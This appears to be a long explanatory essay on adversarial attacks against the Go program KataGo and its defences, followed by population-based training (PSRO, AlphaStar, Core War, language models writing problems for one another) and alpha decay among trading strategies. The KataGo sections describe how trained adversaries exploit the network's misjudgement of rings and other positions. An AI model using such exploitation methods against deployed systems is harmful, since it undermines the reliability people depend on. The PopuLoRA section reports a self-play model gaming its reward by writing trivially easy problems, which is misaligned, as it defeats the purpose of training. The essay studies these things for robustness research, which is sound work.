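KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the first defence in December 2022. He started 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from positions based on the ring attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary's win rate fell to zero, but further training against the defended program raised it to 92 percent. The retrained adversary used a slight variant of the old attack, and its training used 8 percent as much computing as the defended program's.

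In February 2024, Wu added positions from the newer attacks. The adversary that had beaten the December 2023 network in 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits won only 3 percent against the May 2024 network. Another round of training then produced the adversary with the larger ring. Pelrine found this version fairly easy to copy, and beat the December 2023 network with it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

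In the gift attack, which doesn't involve a ring, the adversary steers the game to a point where KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but it can't, because that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid. As a result, one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives an input that marks forbidden moves, and because the gift would gain nothing even if the recapture were legal. But the damage follows within a few moves, so more search usually reveals it. Pelrine could make the attack work only when KataGo used a single visit.

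### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues started with the undefended 2022 network and its original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they first trained the network, which played 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the improved network.

They also played the attackers from every round against the defenders from every round, which amounts to a time-shift test like those on hosts and parasites. With at least 16 visits per move, defenders usually beat the attacker they had trained against and all earlier ones. Attackers also usually beat the defender they had trained against and all earlier ones. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the defenders they had trained against, but the ninth-round attacker could beat those defenders.

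This looks like an arms race. In a cycle, later defenders would have started losing to old attackers again. But the defenders kept learning from the games of all previous rounds, which made that less likely. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but think it probably helped. A defender that learned only from recent games might have forgotten how to beat old attackers. Nine rounds may also be too few to reveal a slow cycle.

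Training against the adversary left the final defender weaker against the undefended 2022 network, which beat it in 66 percent of games at 4,096 visits. This creates a second nontransitive triple, in which the undefended network beats the final defender, which beats the original adversary, which beats the undefended network. A trade-off like this can turn an arms race between hosts and parasites into a cycle, but these defenders had no chance to drop their resistance because they faced an attacker in every round.

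The arms race also failed to produce a secure program. The final defender beat the first eight attackers, but the ninth won 42 percent of games even at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained a separate adversary that had never met the earlier defenders. It led the final defender to build a ring containing "bamboo joints", a pattern of stones that is normally hard to cut. When the adversary threatened to cut a joint, the defender protected it and lost the whole ring, although it could have saved the ring by capturing one of the adversary's many exposed stones.

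This adversary won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. The original adversary had beaten the undefended network 97 percent of the time at 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds made successful attacks harder to find but did not eliminate them.

The separate adversary took 1,401 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, less than 5 percent of the defender's 28,296. The defender's total includes 21,681 days for the original KataGo network and about 6,300 for training the attackers it learned from. Training the defender itself over all nine rounds took only 282 days, about a fifth of what the separate adversary needed. Fixing a known weakness therefore takes much less computing than finding one, and a defender has to find its weaknesses before its opponents do.

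### A different type of network

KataGo's networks at the time were convolutional, so they built up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge a group's safety by a local method that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly relate distant parts of the board. It won two of three games against professionals.

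The original adversary, which loses to amateurs and had never met the transformer-based program, beat it in 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After retraining, the adversary won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore cannot be the only cause of the weakness. A deeper transformer might do better, but Tseng and colleagues doubt that a slightly deeper one would, because theirs misjudged rings even on small boards.

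The researchers now suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that always faces an equally strong copy of itself may never explore the positions in which it misjudges rings. This explanation is plausible, but they reached it by ruling out convolution and did not compare self-play with another way of training. They suggest training against a population of different strategies as a possible remedy.

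### New weaknesses and old ones

When a new attack beats a defended program, the defence may have created a new weakness or merely failed to fix an old one. Researchers can check by trying the attack on versions of the program from before the defence. If it works on them, the weakness is older than the defence. The weakness may still be old if the attack fails, because an adversary adapts to one opponent and may be unable to exploit the same weakness in another.

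Most of the evidence on ring attacks suggests that they exploit old weaknesses. In the nine-round experiment, an attacker that could beat one defender could also beat the earlier ones, including the original undefended network. The adversary with the larger ring had trained against the May 2024 network, but it also won 35 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, compared with 27 percent for the adversary trained against that older network. Wu's additions in February 2024 therefore did not create the weakness to larger rings.

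The same weakness appeared in programs with different defences. The ninth-round attacker won 36 percent of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, which it had never played before. People see all these rings as the same problem, and anyone who can deal with one can deal with the rest. The programs learned to handle the particular rings they had trained on, but this skill did not generalize to other rings.

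The attack with bamboo joints won only 4 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 256 visits. This could mean that the nine rounds created the weakness, or that the adversary was too specialized to exploit it in other networks.

The weakness behind the gift attack seems to be older than the December 2023 network, since Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions this adversary produces. The adversary won no games against the undefended 2022 network, even at four visits per move, which makes the weakness look more like a new one, but it may have been unable to steer older networks into those positions. Tseng and colleagues do not say whether the networks Wu examined date from before he began training KataGo on attack positions, so the defence could still have contributed to the weakness. Training a gift adversary directly against the undefended network would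 be a better test.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since begun switching to transformer networks. Its training website, KataGo Distributed Training, announced the first official release with transformer support on 29 July 2026, and on 25 August that self-play in the main training run would soon switch to transformers. The site describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier KataGo models. The vision transformer experiment gives reason to doubt that this change alone will remove the weakness to rings, although the new networks are much stronger than the one in that experiment.

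The website calculates ratings from games among a variety of networks "to avoid rock-paper-scissors". This reduces the risk that a network gets a high rating just because it is good against one rival. But all the opponents are KataGo networks, so the ratings would not reveal a weakness that only a specially trained adversary exploits.

KataGo also lost a match to a human in July 2026, but for a different reason. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won two of three games with a two-stone head start. According to a Chinese news report, 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), this put him 18.5 points ahead at the start of the deciding game, with an estimated 99 percent chance of winning. He avoided complicated fights, protected his territory and won by 11.5 points. Few people had expected him to win the match, but a win with a head start is consistent with KataGo ranking above every human.

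## Training against a population in StarCraft and Core War

After ring attacks beat Go programs trained by self-play, Tseng and colleagues suggested training against a population of different strategies instead. Other researchers had already adopted population training because an agent that trains only against its latest version can keep winning without getting better overall.

### How self-play goes in circles

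Basic self-play repeatedly adjusts the current agent until it beats a frozen copy of itself. This works well in games where one rating per agent predicts the results. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that in such games a fixed, weak opponent soon teaches an agent nothing, because the agent wins almost every game whether or not it improves. A copy of the agent is always a close match. In these games, beating the latest version also implies beating all the older ones.

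Without transitivity, version 3 of an agent may beat version 2 but lose to version 1. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that starts with rock learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, so the agent appears to improve steadily. The problem can be harder to see in a more complicated game, because an agent may improve in some respects while its choice of opening cycles.

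*Beyond Successful Play* (2026) describes a language model trained against a frozen copy of itself in a 50-round game between a seeker and a hider. The final version earned about 27 points per match against a bot that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, but lost 10 to 12 points per match to GPT-5.4. Results at six stages of training did not improve steadily. This could reflect a cycle, but establishing one would require showing that a later version loses to an earlier version that its predecessors had beaten.

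### Keeping old opponents

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a general remedy called policy-space response oracles. A policy is a strategy, and an oracle is any procedure that finds a good response to given opponents. The method works as follows:

1. Start with a small set of strategies, such as one that plays at random.
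2. Play the strategies against one another and record the average results in a table.
3. Use the table to compute a mixture of the strategies, such as a Nash equilibrium.
4. Train a new strategy against opponents drawn at random from that mixture.
5. Add the new strategy to the set, fill in its results, and return to step 3.

Suppose the set starts with only rock. The only mixture is all rock, so training produces paper. With rock and paper in the set, the equilibrium is all paper, so training produces scissors. Self-play would produce the same three moves but then return to rock. Here, the set now contains all three moves, and the equilibrium is to play each equally often. No response beats that mixture on average, so the process can stop.

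The method is called double oracle when every response is exact and every mixture is an equilibrium. Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in a two-player game with finitely many strategies, though it may have to add every strategy first, as in rock-paper-scissors. In large games, training finds only approximate responses, and counters can be hard to find, as the attacks on KataGo show. The process can therefore stop because the search missed a counter.

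If the mixture in step 3 puts all its weight on the latest strategy, the cycle returns, while equal weights give a version of fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a strategy trained only against an equilibrium mixture may do badly against strategies the mixture leaves out, so they gave every strategy in the set a minimum probability.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared training against several mixtures of opponents in Colonel Blotto, with ten coins to divide among three areas, and in a related game called differentiable Lotto. Self-play did worst in both games when they judged it by its final agent. When they judged it by the best mixture of all the agents it had produced, it still did worst in Lotto, but in Blotto it slightly outperformed training against either the equilibrium mixture or an equal mixture. Much of the benefit in Blotto therefore came from having many strategies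 available at the end, regardless of which opponents they had trained against.

The most successful method in both games trained each agent in the equilibrium mixture only against opponents that it already beat or tied with. Training rock against scissors makes it a better rock. If rock is instead trained to do better against paper, it becomes more like scissors, and doing the same for the other moves makes all three more alike. Building on an agent's strengths is useful even after a population has found an equilibrium. In the disc game, an equal mixture of three evenly spaced points breaks even whether they are near the centre or on the rim, but the rim points win by larger margins against a predictable opponent. The method can go wrong if every agent has a weakness that only one specialist can exploit, because the population then fills up with specialists.

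Old opponents also take up training time. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) found that, in the card game Big 2, an agent trained against its current version did slightly better than one trained against saved earlier versions. The first won 43.5 percent of games against the strongest of three test opponents, and the second won 40.6 percent. The paper suggests that agents learn less from older versions when training is short. But the test opponents were fixed programs, so the comparison does not show which agent was better at beating its own predecessors.

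### How large a population must be

Czarnecki and colleagues asked how many opponents an agent needs to keep. In their idealized spinning-top model, cycles occur only within a layer. The learner keeps a fixed-size population and repeatedly replaces one member with a new strategy that beats every current member.

They prove that this process reaches the top if the population is at least as large as the widest layer or, once its best member is above the widest layer, at least as large as that member's layer. A strategy cannot beat itself or anything in a higher layer, so once the population contains a whole layer, a newcomer that beats every member must come from a higher layer. With a population of one, which amounts to self-play, the learner can circle within a layer forever.

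The condition guarantees progress but is not always necessary. If a layer consists of three strategies that beat one another like rock, paper and scissors, a population of two is enough, because no strategy in the layer beats both of the others.

A similar result holds for Nash clusters, the groups formed by repeatedly finding an equilibrium and removing the strategies in it. If a population includes all of one cluster, a newcomer that beats every member of that cluster must belong to an earlier, stronger one. The newcomer would also beat the cluster's equilibrium mixture on average, which no strategy in that cluster or a later one can do, because the mixture is an equilibrium of the game that remains once earlier clusters are removed.

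They also tested the effect of population size on tables of results from their nine real games. Each run started with the weakest strategies in the table, then repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest strategy that beat the population on average, a rule chosen to make the test hard. Small populations cycled without improving. Larger ones improved but then got stuck cycling among stronger strategies. Above a critical size, which depended on the game, almost all populations reached the best strategies.

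In the disc game, populations of every size kept cycling. That game has no higher level to reach, although a population can still provide a safe mixture of strategies. In a purely additive game, a population of one was enough.

The required population size is hard to calculate in practice, because finding the widest layer would mean searching the whole game, and anyone who could do that could solve the game directly. Czarnecki and colleagues instead use the theorem to explain why limited populations often work. The theorem also suggests that a learner that starts out strong, for example by imitating human players, needs fewer opponents because it starts where the layers are narrower.

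A learner that cannot keep every opponent has to choose which ones to keep. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*, Anne, Turati and colleagues (2026) selected opponents that ranked the other side differently by difficulty. One cat, for example, might do worst against a fast mouse and another against a mouse that hides. In a fully transitive game, every cat would rank the mice in the same order. In three games (Pong, a cat-and-mouse game, and a game of pursuers and evaders), using tournaments to compare these rankings produced stronger and more varied strategies than selecting opponents by how differently they moved.

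### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for StarCraft II, was the best-known use of population training. Its designers warned that an agent in self-play could keep beating its current version while forgetting how to beat older ones, and so cycle through strategies without improving. They kept a league of past agents as opponents and added exploiters, which were trained to find the other agents' weaknesses. The exploiters were like the adversary that beat KataGo, except that the main agents then trained against them.

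The league used some members as opponents more often than others. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains that fictitious self-play, which uses all past opponents equally, wastes many games on weak ones. AlphaStar's prioritized version chooses each opponent with a probability that depends on *x*, the learner's chance of beating it. One rule makes the probability proportional to (1 − *x*)^*p*, where a higher *p* shifts more games to difficult opponents. If a learner beats three opponents 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time and *p* is 2, it plays them in about 1, 23 and 76 percent of its games. Another rule uses *x*(1 − *x*), which favours evenly matched opponents and gives shares of about 21, 58 and 21 percent.

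Czarnecki and colleagues interpret the exploiters as a way of covering the different styles at a given level of skill. They also cite the exploiters as evidence that training can produce agents that meet its requirements but still have serious weaknesses.

### Programs that fight for memory

Core War, a programming game from 1984, has a much simpler setting. Programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and take turns executing one instruction. Instructions and data are stored together, so a warrior can overwrite an opponent's next instruction with one that crashes the opponent. Some warriors scatter such instructions through memory, some copy themselves, and others search for opponents before attacking.

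In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved warriors by having a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write and modify programs, which a simulator then tested. The search sorted programs by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best program of each kind. When it kept only one program overall, it did worse, especially in later rounds.

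A duel awards two points at a steady rate over the match, split equally among the surviving warriors. If one warrior crashes halfway through, it gets half a point and the other gets one and a half. The warrior with the higher score wins.

The first experiment had no Red Queen dynamics, because each opponent stayed the same. The researchers ran a separate 1,000-step search for a program to beat each of 294 human-written warriors. Together, the resulting programs beat 89.1 percent of the human warriors and beat or tied with 96.3 percent (283). Without evolution, a single program from the language model beat 1.7 percent on average, and sets of eight together beat 22.1 percent.

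On average, however, each evolved program beat or tied only 27.9 percent of the human warriors. The collective result is easier to achieve because a human warrior counts toward it if any of the 294 evolved programs beats or ties it, and one of those programs had trained specifically to beat it. The programs had learned to counter particular opponents rather than to play well in general.

In the second experiment, the opponents changed. The researchers began 96 separate runs, each with a different human warrior. In the first round, they searched for a program to beat that warrior. In later rounds, they searched for one that did well in a battle against the champions of earlier rounds. The full version kept a long history of champions, and other versions kept only the last one or the last three. The researchers tested each champion in duels with 317 human warriors it had not trained against.

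Champions beat or tied with a growing share of these warriors as the rounds went on. One particularly successful program beat 80.1 percent of them and beat or tied with 84.5 percent. Champions from different runs also became more alike in how well they did against each human warrior, but not in their code. Kumar and colleagues compare this to convergent evolution, in which unrelated species evolve similar traits, such as eyes. The convergence was weak. It appeared only in combined data from many runs, and full convergence at the observed rate would take an exponential number of rounds.

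### What the design builds in

Keeping the last ten champions as opponents instead of only the last one reduced rock-paper-scissors cycles among champions by 77 percent. The design makes this result likely, because if every champion beat all its predecessors in duels, the latest of any three would beat the other two and they could not form a cycle. Some cycles remained, partly because the search did not always succeed and partly because it scored programs in battles with several opponents, whereas the researchers counted cycles in duels.

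Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that change within each run also slows partly because of how the training is set up. Each added opponent makes up a smaller share of the opposition, from half for the second to 10% for the tenth, so the task changes less and less as the history grows.

The rise in general ability is more informative, because the search never rewarded programs for beating the 317 human warriors. It also occurred when programs trained against only the previous champion, so it did not require a long list of opponents. But even then, each round's search started with all the earlier champions as material to modify. A version without that material would better test whether changing opponents is enough by itself to raise general ability.

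Kumar and colleagues did not expect separate runs to converge, but some convergence could follow from the programs getting better. Two programs that each beat or tie with 90 percent of the same opponents must both do so against at least 80 percent of them, while two that each succeed against half may have no successes in common. The runs also shared a language model, a scoring rule and a way of sorting programs, any of which could have favoured similar behaviour.

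The old champions never adapted, so only one side evolved in each round, whereas hosts and parasites change together. The experiment therefore cannot show whether programs adapting to one another would escalate without a rule that keeps old opponents in play.

### Language models that set one another problems

Several research groups now train language models with a similar arrangement, in which one model writes problems, another tries to solve them, and each adapts to the other. In *PopuLoRA* (Creus Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026), four teachers wrote programming problems for four students. All eight were variants of the same 7-billion-parameter model. A teacher's reward for a valid problem was 1 minus the fraction of attempts that succeeded, or 0 if every attempt failed, as with an impossible problem. A problem solved in one of eight attempts therefore earned 0.875.

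When a single model wrote and solved its own problems, it soon solved almost all of them, because it had learned to write easy ones. By step 100, some required only multiplying a number by three. With separate teachers and students, the problems became more complex and the advantage moved back and forth between the two sides. The teachers and students also did better than the single model on outside tests, averaging 27.0 percent compared with 17.3 percent on a set of recent competition problems. Even with just one teacher and one student, the problems did not become trivial, so part of the benefit comes from separating the roles and does not require a larger population.

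Creus Castanyer and colleagues call the alternating advantage an arms race. The growing complexity of the problems supports this, but the advantage could also alternate in a cycle. A time-shift test, in which later students attempt earlier teachers' problems, would distinguish the two.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *R-Diverse*, while trying to improve R-Zero, an earlier method that, according to *SPADE* (2026), stops making progress after a few iterations. In their experiments with a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Zero's average score on mathematics tests fell from 49.1 after three iterations to 42.9 after five, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6. R-Zero penalized the question writer for repeating itself within a batch but not for reusing questions from earlier iterations. The share of questions that another model judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from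 71 to 84 percent.

The question writer kept returning to the same kinds of question, which the researchers call "cross-iteration mode cycling". This is not a cycle of dominance, because no versions of the question writer beat one another in a circle. To reduce the repetition, the researchers stored old questions, penalized new ones that resembled them, and mixed some of the old ones into the solver's training. The share of repeated questions then fell from 59 to 53 percent, and the average score reached 52.6 after five iterations.

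For the time-shift test, they gave solvers from each iteration 200 questions from every iteration. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Questions from | Solver after iteration 1 | Solver after iteration 3 | Solver after iteration 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Iteration 1** | 55.0 | 58.5 | 60.5 |
| **Iteration 2** | 50.5 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| **Iteration 3** | 47.5 | 51.5 | 56.5 |
| **Iteration 4** | 43.5 | 48.0 | 51.0 |
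| **Iteration 5** | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.5 |

Later solvers did better on both old and new questions, and later questions were generally harder for all the solvers, which is the pattern of an arms race. Many of the individual differences are small for samples of 200, but they are in the same direction. Because the solvers continued to practise on old questions, the test does not show what would have happened without that practice.

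### Language models that improve game-playing code

Other groups have language models rewrite programs that compete directly. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that improves programs against one fixed opponent until progress stops, then replaces that opponent with a stronger one. Each new opponent is meant to force the search to remove more weaknesses. But if the game is nontransitive, a program can beat the newest opponent and still lose to an older one.

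Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Evaluation*, instead added each new champion to the existing opponents. Their programs controlled teams of three in a maritime game of capture the flag. When progress stalled, the search doubled the weight of the opponent that the champion did worst against. The resulting programs won 61.7 percent of games against unfamiliar opponents, compared with 34.2 and 31.2 percent for two methods that used fixed opponents with the same language model and number of iterations. The better of those two showed its weakness only against unfamiliar opponents. Against familiar ones, it won 78.0 percent of games, slightly more than the new method's 74.3 percent.

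Besides keeping champions, the new method replayed promising candidates in 20 games per opponent, because scores from three games had almost no relation to those from longer tests. In single runs with another language model, removing these longer tests lowered the overall score from 0.521 to 0.385, while removing the champions lowered it only to 0.450, a drop that was not statistically significant. Inaccurate scores may cause the search to keep the wrong champions, and training against those is less useful.

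## Crowding, decay and competition among trading strategies

Traders also face rivals who adapt, but they affect one another mostly through prices rather than in separate matches. A fund that buys an underpriced share pushes its price up, which leaves less profit for the next fund with the same idea. A trading strategy's success therefore depends on how much money is invested in it and on what the rest of the market does.

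### Strategies as species

According to the efficient markets hypothesis, prices reflect all available information because traders exploit any predictable profit until it is gone. Taken literally, this is paradoxical, because if no such profits were left, nobody would have a reason to look for them, and nothing would keep prices efficient.

*Market force, ecology, and evolution* (Farmer, 2002) compares a trading strategy to a species and the capital invested in it to the size of the species' population. Strategies profit from patterns in prices, some of which are created by other strategies. In Farmer's models, trend followers cause short-term trends, and a mixture of trend followers and value investors can produce booms and busts.

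Lo used evolutionary ideas in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis* (2004) to reconcile efficient markets with evidence that investors are often irrational. In *Adaptive Markets and the New World Order* (2011), he describes investors as intelligent but fallible, and expects a market's efficiency to vary as its environment and mix of investors change. One implication is that alpha, a strategy's return beyond what its exposure to known risks explains, tends to turn into beta, the return that such exposure does explain. A return that once took rare skill can become the ordinary reward for holding a well-known kind of portfolio.

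### A market with three strategies

*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) develops the analogy in a small simulated market. Traders divide their money between a bond that pays 1 percent a year and a stock with fluctuating dividends. Value investors estimate the stock's worth from past dividends and buy more when the price is below their estimate. Trend followers buy when the price has been rising and sell when it has been falling. Noise traders act mostly at random, with a slight preference for buying when the stock is cheap. Traders reinvest their profits, so a strategy's share of total wealth grows when it earns more than the average, much as in the replicator equation.

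To see how the strategies affect one another, the researchers varied the wealth of each and recalculated the average returns of all three. The table gives the results near the point where those returns are equal. The numbers are rates of change, so only their signs and relative sizes matter.

| | More noise-trader wealth | More value-investor wealth | More trend-follower wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
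| **Noise traders' return** | −0.89 | +0.89 | +0.82 |
| **Value investors' return** | +26.6 | −10.6 | +22.4 |
| **Trend followers' return** | +11.1 | +15.2 | −19.3 |

The numbers on the diagonal are negative because of crowding, which means each strategy earns less as more money follows it. Trend followers suffer most. All the other numbers are positive, so each strategy earns more when either of the others grows. Extra money in one strategy pushes prices out of balance, and the other two can profit from that.

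These relationships change with the distribution of wealth. Trend followers became predators of value investors when value investors held 55 percent of the wealth. Extra money for trend followers then lowered value investors' returns, while extra money for value investors still raised trend followers' returns.

Scholl and colleagues also tested which strategies each one profits from by removing the others one at a time. With 80 percent of the wealth in trend following, 15 percent in value investing and 5 percent in noise trading, value investors profited from the presence of noise traders, trend followers from that of value investors, and noise traders from that of trend followers. This cycle resembles rock-paper-scissors but does not establish nontransitive dominance, because the test shows only whether a strategy would earn less if another disappeared. Two strategies can each benefit from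 the other's presence, as the positive numbers in the table suggest. The cycle also does not imply that wealth rotates among the three strategies. Scholl and colleagues leave open whether markets have lasting oscillations like those of predators and prey.

From most starting points, wealth moves on average towards a balance of roughly 43 percent in noise trading, 34 percent in value investing and 23 percent in trend following. Each strategy then earns about 2.05 percent a year, hardly more than the 2 percent from simply holding the stock. In individual runs, however, chance overwhelms this tendency, and the market was often still more than 20 percent away from the balance after 200 simulated years. Changing how eagerly investors chase past returns hardly affected the speed of the approach, but changing the volatility of noise trading affected it substantially. The approach is slow because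 noisy returns make it hard to tell which strategy is better.

These shifts in wealth affect prices. In one 200-year run, the wealth of the three strategies accounted for 79 percent of the variation in the stock's volatility. Volatility was highest when value investors suddenly lost money while trend followers were rich.

Markets may also fail to settle for reasons other than noise. *An Inherent Instability of Efficient Markets* (Patzelt and Pawelzik, 2013) presents a different model, in which successful strategies gain influence over prices. Predictable price changes disappeared, as the efficient markets hypothesis would suggest, but a market close to perfect balance became extremely sensitive to small disturbances, which could set off large price swings.

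### Three ways to lose an edge

*Alpha decay is* the decline of a strategy's alpha over time. One cause is overfitting. A researcher who tries hundreds of rules on the same historical data will find some that worked by luck, and their returns will fall on new data even if no other trader has heard of them. Another cause is crowding, in which imitators adopt the same strategy and compete away its profits. A third is a counter-strategy, which profits from the strategy's predictable behaviour. For example, if a fund always buys certain shares on the last day of the month, a rival can buy them the day before and sell them to the fund at a higher price.

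Only the counter-strategy resembles paper beating rock. Crowding is a form of frequency dependence, and it can occur with a single strategy. Suppose that a strategy returns 12 percent a year when hardly anyone uses it, and 2 percentage points less for every billion dollars invested in it. With *K* billion dollars invested, its return in percent is

12 − 2*K*.

If investors can get 4 percent elsewhere, they will keep adding money until the strategy also returns 4 percent, which happens at 4 billion dollars. The strategy then has no advantage left, even though nobody has found a way to beat it. A single owner would stop at 2 billion dollars, where the strategy returns 8 percent and its profit exceeds that of the alternative by the largest amount, 80 million dollars a year. Imitators have no reason to stop there, because each ignores the harm to the others. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*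 (2026) describes a similar result from a model by Jonathan Berk and Richard Green, in which capital flows towards a source of alpha until returns reach the break-even level.

Another strategy might return 10 − 2*K* percent, where *K* is the amount invested in that strategy alone, in billions of dollars. With equal amounts in each, the original strategy always returns 2 percentage points more. Investors will still use both, with 4 billion dollars in the better one and 3 billion in the worse one, because both then return 4 percent. A market can therefore support a variety of strategies without having strategies that counter one another in a circle.

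Crowding can produce cycles by itself. Suppose investors look at last year's return, add a billion dollars for every percentage point above 4, and withdraw a billion for every point below. If the original strategy starts with 2 billion, it returns 8 percent and attracts another 4 billion. With 6 billion it returns nothing, so investors withdraw 4 billion, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. This happens only because investors overreact. If they moved half a billion per percentage point instead, the amount invested would go straight to 4 billion and stay there.

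A strategy that loses popularity and later recovers is weak evidence of nontransitive dominance. Stronger evidence would be three strategies where the first gains at the expense of the second, the second at the expense of the third, and the third at the expense of the first. Showing this requires data on who traded with whom, which Scholl and colleagues point out few researchers can get.

### Returns before and after publication

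Academic journals provide an unusual opportunity to study alpha decay, because they put a date on the moment when a strategy became widely known. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies, with data up to 2013. For each predictor, they simulated a portfolio that bought the fifth of stocks with the highest predicted returns and sold short the fifth with the lowest. (To sell short is to sell borrowed shares, which pays off if the price falls.)

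| Period | Average length | Average monthly return | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data used in the original study** | 323 months | 0.582% | – |
| **After that data, before publication** | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| **After publication** | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

The estimated declines come from a regression that gives each predictor its own baseline, so they differ slightly from the declines in the simple averages, which are 31 and 55 percent.

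The gap between the end of the data and publication helps separate overfitting from imitation. If a predictor worked only by luck, its returns should fall as soon as the original data end. If traders learn about it from the journal, its returns should fall again after publication. McLean and Pontiff treat the 26 percent decline before publication as the most that overfitting could explain, since some traders may have read the paper early. They attribute at least the further decline of 32 percentage points to publication.

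They also found signs that traders imitated published strategies. After publication, trading volume rose in the stocks concerned, and short sellers concentrated more on stocks with low predicted returns. A strategy's returns also became more correlated with those of other published strategies and less correlated with those of strategies not yet published. Returns fell less where trading against the mispricing was costly or risky, as with illiquid stocks. These findings are consistent with crowding and harder to explain by overfitting alone.

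*Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) raises a difficulty for this interpretation. The researchers generated about 29,000 accounting ratios mechanically, chose those that had predicted returns well during the periods covered by published studies, and followed them afterwards. The published predictors kept 53 percent of their original returns and the mechanical ones kept 51 percent. Since predictors that no journal had selected decayed about as much, publication may not have caused the decay. But the comparison does not rule out imitation, because the mechanical search turned up many of the same themes as the journals, such as investment and share issuance. Traders could have exploited both groups at the same time, whether or not they read the papers.

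In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) tried to predict which strategies would decay most. The year of publication alone explained 30 percent of the variation. Strategies published later decayed more, which could reflect either more crowded markets or more overfitted research. Signs of overfitting, such as a complicated formula or results that depended on a few extreme observations, explained another 15 percent. Measures of how easily traders could exploit a strategy added little.

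Overfitting cannot be the whole explanation either. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* mentions a 2023 study of 153 strategies in 93 countries, in which most of the strategies held up on new data. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, also regard the published strategies as genuine discoveries, but find that little of their return remains. They examined about 200 strategies and compared the returns across all stocks with those among roughly the 3,000 largest, which big funds can trade more easily. The table shows the median monthly return before trading costs.

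| | All stocks | Larger stocks |
|---|---|---|
| **Up to 2005** | 0.48% | 0.26% |
| **From 2006** | 0.19% | 0.07% |

In the bottom right cell, the results varied across strategies barely more than if every strategy had been worthless. The best strategy earned 0.66 percent a month, but only 0.06 percent after an adjustment for luck. Chen and Welch attribute the decline over time partly to publication and partly to cheaper, faster electronic trading, which would have reduced returns even without publication.

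The shape of a decline in returns cannot establish whether crowding caused it. Lee (2025), in *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*, points out that changes in risk, volatility, trading costs or the sample, as well as chance, can all look like crowding. An earlier version of the paper treated the gap between a strategy's actual performance and a fitted decay curve as a measure of crowding. The revision shows that such measures can mislead. With completely random returns, months in which a strategy's average return over the past 36 months was negative were 1.61 times as likely to contain a crash as other months, because the average included the crash month itself. The average did not help predict crashes in the following month.

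Tracking an old strategy's returns in later years is half of a time-shift test, since it sets a past competitor against future opponents. The other half, setting a modern strategy against past opponents, is harder in finance. A researcher can run a modern strategy on data from 1980, but its designer may have used those data to build it, and the simulated trades do not move 1980 prices. Studies that follow old strategies forward show that they generally earn less against later traders. Crowding, counter-strategies and better-equipped rivals would all have that effect. None of these studies shows old strategies regularly regaining their returns, as a cycle would require.

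### Three days in August 2007

Crowding usually erodes profits gradually, but it can also cause sudden losses. In the week of 6 August 2007, several successful quantitative hedge funds, which use computer models to choose trades, lost more than was possible according to their models. Many were market-neutral, meaning they balanced purchases with short sales so that a general rise or fall in share prices would hardly affect them.

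Because the funds kept their positions secret, Khandani and Lo (2007) used a simple strategy as a gauge in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* Each day it bought stocks that had done worse than average the day before and sold short those that had done better, with each position proportional to the stock's difference from the average. The strategy makes money when prices bounce back after a temporary rush to buy or sell, but loses when a large investor keeps selling, because the previous day's losers then fall again.

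Before trading costs, the strategy would have earned an average of 1.38 percent a day in 1995, 0.57 percent in 1998 and 0.13 percent in 2007. Over the same period, the money in hedge funds with related approaches grew to over 160 billion dollars. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline to competition and better technology, among other causes. Funds could maintain their returns by borrowing more. To earn as much in 2007 as in 1998, a fund with this strategy would have needed almost 9 dollars of combined long and short positions for each dollar of its own capital, up from 2.

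| | 7 August | 8 August | 9 August | 10 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Return at 2:1 leverage** | −1.16% | −2.83% | −2.86% | +5.92% |
| **Return at 8:1 leverage** | −4.64% | −11.33% | −11.43% | +23.67% |

At 8:1 leverage, the strategy would have lost about a quarter of its capital in three days and recovered most of it on the fourth. Khandani and Lo added the daily returns to get −1.7 percent for the week, but compounding them gives about −5.5 percent. A fund that cut its positions on Thursday to limit losses would have missed much of Friday's recovery.

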